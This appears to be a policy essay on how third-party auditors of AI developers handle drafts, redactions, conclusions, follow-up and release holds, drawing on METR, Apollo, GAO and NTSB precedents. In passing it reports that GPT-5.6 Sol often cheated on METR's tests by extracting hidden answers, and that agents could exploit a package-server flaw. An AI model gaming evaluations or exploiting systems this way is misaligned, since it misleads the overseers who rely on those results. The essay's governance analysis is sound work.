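Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI's restart of its tests on July 7 and drafted two findings: the person who approved the restart had never seen the responders' notes of June 27, and the package server still had a flaw that agents could use. Publishing either of these hypothetical findings would embarrass the company, but only the second would help an attacker. The auditor should therefore handle them differently when preparing them for publication.

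| Step | Who should decide | Time allowed | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual check | The auditor, after hearing the developer | 10 business days | The developer argues over wording until the finding is harmless |
| Repair of a dangerous flaw | The auditor | Up to 90 days, for that flaw only | The developer uses one flaw to delay the whole report |
| Redaction | The body that appointed the auditor, after hearing both sides | 10 business days | The developer calls embarrassing evidence a trade secret |
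| Publication | The auditor | A date fixed in the contract | An auditor who wants more work lets the date slip |
| Written response | The chief executive | 30 days | The company promises to "review" the matter |
| Follow-up | The auditor or its successor | 6 months | The developer marks its own work as complete |
| Escalation | The appointing body | On the first missed deadline | The auditor threatens it to win a minor argument |

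### Checking the draft and repairing flaws

The developer should see a draft because outsiders make mistakes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, usually gives an agency between 7 and 30 days to comment on a draft. GAO prints the agency's response letter in the final report, so readers can judge the objections.

METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey went through more rounds. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a full draft on April 14, and finished on April 27. It published the review on May 8, nine weeks after it started. These exchanges let Anthropic correct METR's errors, but they also let Anthropic correct its own. Because METR produced two versions of the review, those corrections didn't hide Anthropic's original mistakes. An auditor could do this with less work by listing every finding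 it dropped or softened after the developer's check, with the reason for each change.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to repair one, or 7 if attackers are already exploiting it. It then publishes even if the maker hasn't finished, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

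In the invented audit, a repair period makes sense for the package server but not for the unread notes, because knowing that an executive didn't read them wouldn't help anyone hack the company. The auditor should publish the finding about the notes on schedule and state that it is withholding another finding until a given date.

### The publication terms in force

Developers have given up some control over publication during 2026. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. In the spring,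 Anthropic could similarly have vetoed the entire review of its staff survey, though it removed nothing. By October, 春夏冬 reported, Anthropic had no veto over METR's risk analyses.

These are the main terms that now apply:

| Engagement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about it | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended heavily on it | None on the conclusions about risk |
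| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Facts learned from employees need OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

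Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, contain the best clause in the table. But the word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room to keep an unfavourable finding unpublished by citing confidentiality, because such a finding about an unreleased model will nearly always include something confidential. Someone outside the company needs to decide whether confidentiality is the real reason.

The limit on internal models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, the kind behind the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in it, it could include the result in the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee but would have to leave it out of the public version. The committee might act on the warning, but nobody outside would know it had received one.

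A delay of six months would keep most of OpenAI's plans from competitors without burying the finding permanently.

When OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's statement under the attestation rule, the reason is unclear. The employee may have been wrong, the fact may be secret, or the company may not have checked. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers will still have to guess why. OpenAI could fix this by marking each statement true, false, secret or unknown within ten days. Apollo could then publish how many statements received each answer.

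### Saying what is missing

A redacted report can mislead readers who don't know what was removed. An evaluator can help by saying that the developer removed something, whether it mattered to the conclusions, and whether seeing it would make a reader more or less worried. Evaluators have begun to insist on some of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

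The process behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most fully documented example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

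Near the top, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It was also unusually frank about what that sentence didn't cover:

- Any company could leave without METR announcing it, until it had approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, and readers can't know whether there was ever a fifth.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several interesting details that METR didn't flag.
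- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to keep good relations with the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

As the last item shows, a redaction statement can cover only what a company removed from a draft, not what the evaluator chose to leave out. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was sensible to omit a claim it couldn't defend. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a company that looks worse than its competitors has a strong reason to improve. METR itself wants later assessments to follow clearer disclosure standards.

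Unannounced withdrawal is the easiest problem to fix. An evaluator can publish the list of participants on the day work begins, so that people can tell if one later drops out. Fewer companies might then agree to a voluntary pilot, which is probably why METR let participants withdraw without an announcement. A company under a legal duty to be audited couldn't decline to take part.

In November METR tried a more detailed form of disclosure. Its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. According to Brinsa, it also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The METR staff who worked on the assessment didn't all agree on the result, so someone else who saw the same evidence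 might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The two kinds should be treated differently, because instructions for an attack may stay dangerous for years, while a training method may lose most of its commercial value once competitors have found it or moved on. Each commercial redaction should therefore expire after, say, 12 months, unless the developer persuades the appointing body to renew it. A second audit team could read the full version immediately and publish whether it agrees.

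### Forms of conclusion

Financial auditors reach one of four standard conclusions, which an auditor of an AI developer's decisions could adapt:

| Conclusion | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Clean | The stated reasons were the real ones, and the evidence supported them |
| Qualified | The same, except for a specific problem or gap |
| Adverse | The problems are so serious or widespread that readers should not rely on the developer's account |
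| Unable to conclude | So much evidence is missing that it could change the whole result |

Here is an invented example of a qualified conclusion, using the trial of 120 novices from the decision record for Model M:

> We examined 22 of the developer's 40 important decisions this year: all 12 high-stakes decisions and 10 others that we chose at random. In every case except the release of Model M, the deciders relied on the reasons they recorded, and the evidence supported those reasons. The safety committee released Model M because it believed that the model raised novices' success at a hazardous task by less than 10 percentage points. Its trial was too small to show this, so we do not know whether the model exceeds that limit. The developer withheld 3 of the 640 documents we requested, saying they were legal advice, but we found the same facts elsewhere. At its request, we also left out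 the details of the task. Neither omission affected our conclusion. The developer should apply its stricter safeguards to Model M until a larger trial shows whether the model exceeds the limit, or explain within 30 days why it will not.

If the auditor had found the same fault in ten of the 22 decisions, the conclusion should have been adverse. A single fault could also justify an adverse conclusion if the decision was dangerous enough, so the auditor should explain how it weighed the number of faults against their seriousness.

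METR's reviews grade each problem separately, which helps readers because a single overall verdict can hide a serious fault. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about the conclusion without overturning it, and a critical one would probably make METR disagree with it. METR found no critical issues in its review of the staff survey, but it might have rated some issues critical if it had not had outside evidence about the model.

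METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an auditor can still reach a conclusion when a test fails. The test estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated often, for example by extracting the hidden answers. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model fell short of the company's critical threshold for self-improvement.

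A developer that expects an adverse conclusion could withhold evidence so that the auditor can't reach one. Readers may then assume that "unable to conclude" reflects a technical difficulty rather than the developer's refusal. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale have warned that limits on Apollo's access to OpenAI could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion should state who caused the gap in evidence. If the developer withheld evidence that it could safely have shown, the consequences should be the same as for an adverse conclusion.

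### What makes organisations act

Public bodies have issued findings without the power to enforce them for decades, and some have kept careful records of the response.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the law requires a written answer within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. Private companies don't have to reply, though the NTSB asks them to. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients acted acceptably on about four-fifths of them.

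One of the NTSB's recommendations took half a century to be carried out. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic controls to stop trains that pass signals or go too fast. The railways resisted because of the cost, and the NTSB went on to investigate more than 150 accidents that such controls could have prevented. The industry acted when Congress set a legal deadline in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing the controls in 2020, five years after the original deadline.

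GAO has a more powerful audience in Congress, which controls the budgets of the agencies GAO audits. An agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about GAO's recommendations. In its 2024 fiscal year, GAO reported that agencies had implemented 70 percent of the recommendations it had made four years earlier, down from 75 percent the year before and below its target of 80 percent.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's wider policy recommendations within 60 days, but can reject them. By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters of them as implemented or in progress.

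A 2023 case shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding decisions and its recommendations. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board overruled Meta's decision to leave the video up, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, which would have stopped him from posting more videos there during that time. That recommendation was not binding, and Meta refused.

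Evidence on consequences comes from Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent. It attributed most of the fall to officials' fear of legal and other penalties rather than of losing an election. Corruption differs from a poorly reasoned model release, but the result suggests that publicity works better when someone can act on the findings.

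### What an implementation rate measures

The rates for the NTSB, GAO and the Oversight Board look similar but measure different things, so ranking the three bodies by these percentages would be meaningless. GAO waits four years before it counts, the NTSB's figure covers its whole history, and the Oversight Board's includes work that Meta hasn't finished.

A high implementation rate shows that the recipient usually engages with the findings, and a sudden fall is worth investigating. But a high rate doesn't show that the audit caused the changes. If a developer implements 16 of 20 recommendations, its rate is 80 percent, but if it had already planned 6 of those 16, the audit caused at most 10 changes. The rate also doesn't reflect how important the rejected recommendations were. The 4 it rejected might include the most important one, such as the only one that would have delayed a release.

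Auditors can also raise the rate at which their recommendations are adopted by asking for easy changes. A team that asks only for better record-keeping might reach 95 percent, while one that asks a company to stop using a profitable model might reach 50 percent and prevent more harm. The Oversight Board partly addresses this problem by distinguishing changes it can verify through published information from those that Meta only reports or describes as work it already does.

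An AI auditor should publish how serious each recommendation is, when the developer answered it, whether the developer had already planned the change, and what evidence proved the change was complete. The six-month follow-up should test whether the change works. For the finding about the unread notes, the auditor should pick several recent alerts and check who opened them and when, because a new rule that executives must read alerts wouldn't be enough.

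GAO's four-year wait would be much too long, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so would release about 13 more in that time.

### Who should receive the answer

The least burdensome option is to ask a developer to follow an auditor's recommendations or explain publicly why it won't. British listed companies have done this since the 1990s with a code of good governance. The approach suits AI because an auditor's advice will sometimes be wrong, and a company with a better idea can defend it. But a company can also publish a vague explanation and wait for people to lose interest. Its answer should therefore address each finding, name the person responsible and give a date, and the auditor should say publicly whether it considers the answer adequate.

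A board committee can read the evidence that the public version leaves out and order the executives to act. It's a good recipient for findings about managers, but not for findings about its own decisions.

A regulator can also see secrets, and it doesn't depend on the developer's success. But it may lack technical staff, or may not want to confront a politically popular company. The auditor should report a critical finding to the regulator and the board on the same day, so that neither can later claim the other was handling it.

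In finance, an auditor's conclusion gets most of its force from a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a public company's accounts if the auditor gave an adverse opinion on them or couldn't reach an opinion. The company normally has to correct the accounts or supply the missing evidence before it can sell new shares to the public. No American rule imposes a comparable consequence on an AI developer that receives an adverse audit. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the AI Act, and can fine it for refusing, but an adverse audit doesn't automatically trigger either step.

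### Whether an auditor should be able to block a release

The case for an auditor's veto is that some releases can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a critical report a month later comes too late to withdraw them. The developer also has much less reason to answer an auditor after the launch. If it knows the auditor can stop a release, it will probably supply the evidence early and fix problems before the auditor has to use the veto.

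The first argument against giving auditors a veto is that they would often be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could verify cleanly. Cotra worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. If so, a veto would often rest on one organisation's opinion.

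Suppose 5 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. A good auditor objects to 4 of the 5, and mistakenly objects to 10 of the 95 safe ones. Only 4 of its 14 objections are right, so if it had a permanent veto, it would block 10 safe models to stop 4 dangerous ones. That would still be justified if each dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but clearly not if the worst result were a rise in spam.

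A veto would also lead auditors to object too often, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice if they wrongly blocked a useful one. Developers would fight harder over who the auditor was and what evidence to share. An auditor that had approved a release would also share responsibility for it, which would make the auditor a poor judge of that release later.

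A hold until the developer answers would avoid most of these problems. The auditor could stop a release for up to 14 days, during which the chief executive would have to reply to the finding in writing. The developer could then go ahead, unless the board or a regulator with the legal power to do so extended the hold. In the example, the ten safe models would be delayed by at most 20 weeks in total. The four dangerous ones might still be released, but only after the chief executive had signed a reply to a specific warning, which could later be used as evidence in court.

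The grounds for a hold should be facts an auditor can check, such as a required test that nobody ran, a decision that broke the company's own release rule, or a report the decision-maker never opened. Cotra's objection is much weaker here, because an auditor can use a log to check whether someone opened a file even if nobody can measure how dangerous the model is. An auditor who merely thinks the model is too risky should publish that opinion and notify the regulator, but shouldn't be able to impose a hold.

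A hold would need an exception for urgent security repairs, since delaying them could cause harm. The appointing body should also publish how many holds each auditor imposed and how many were based on factual mistakes, and it should replace any auditor who keeps getting the facts wrong.
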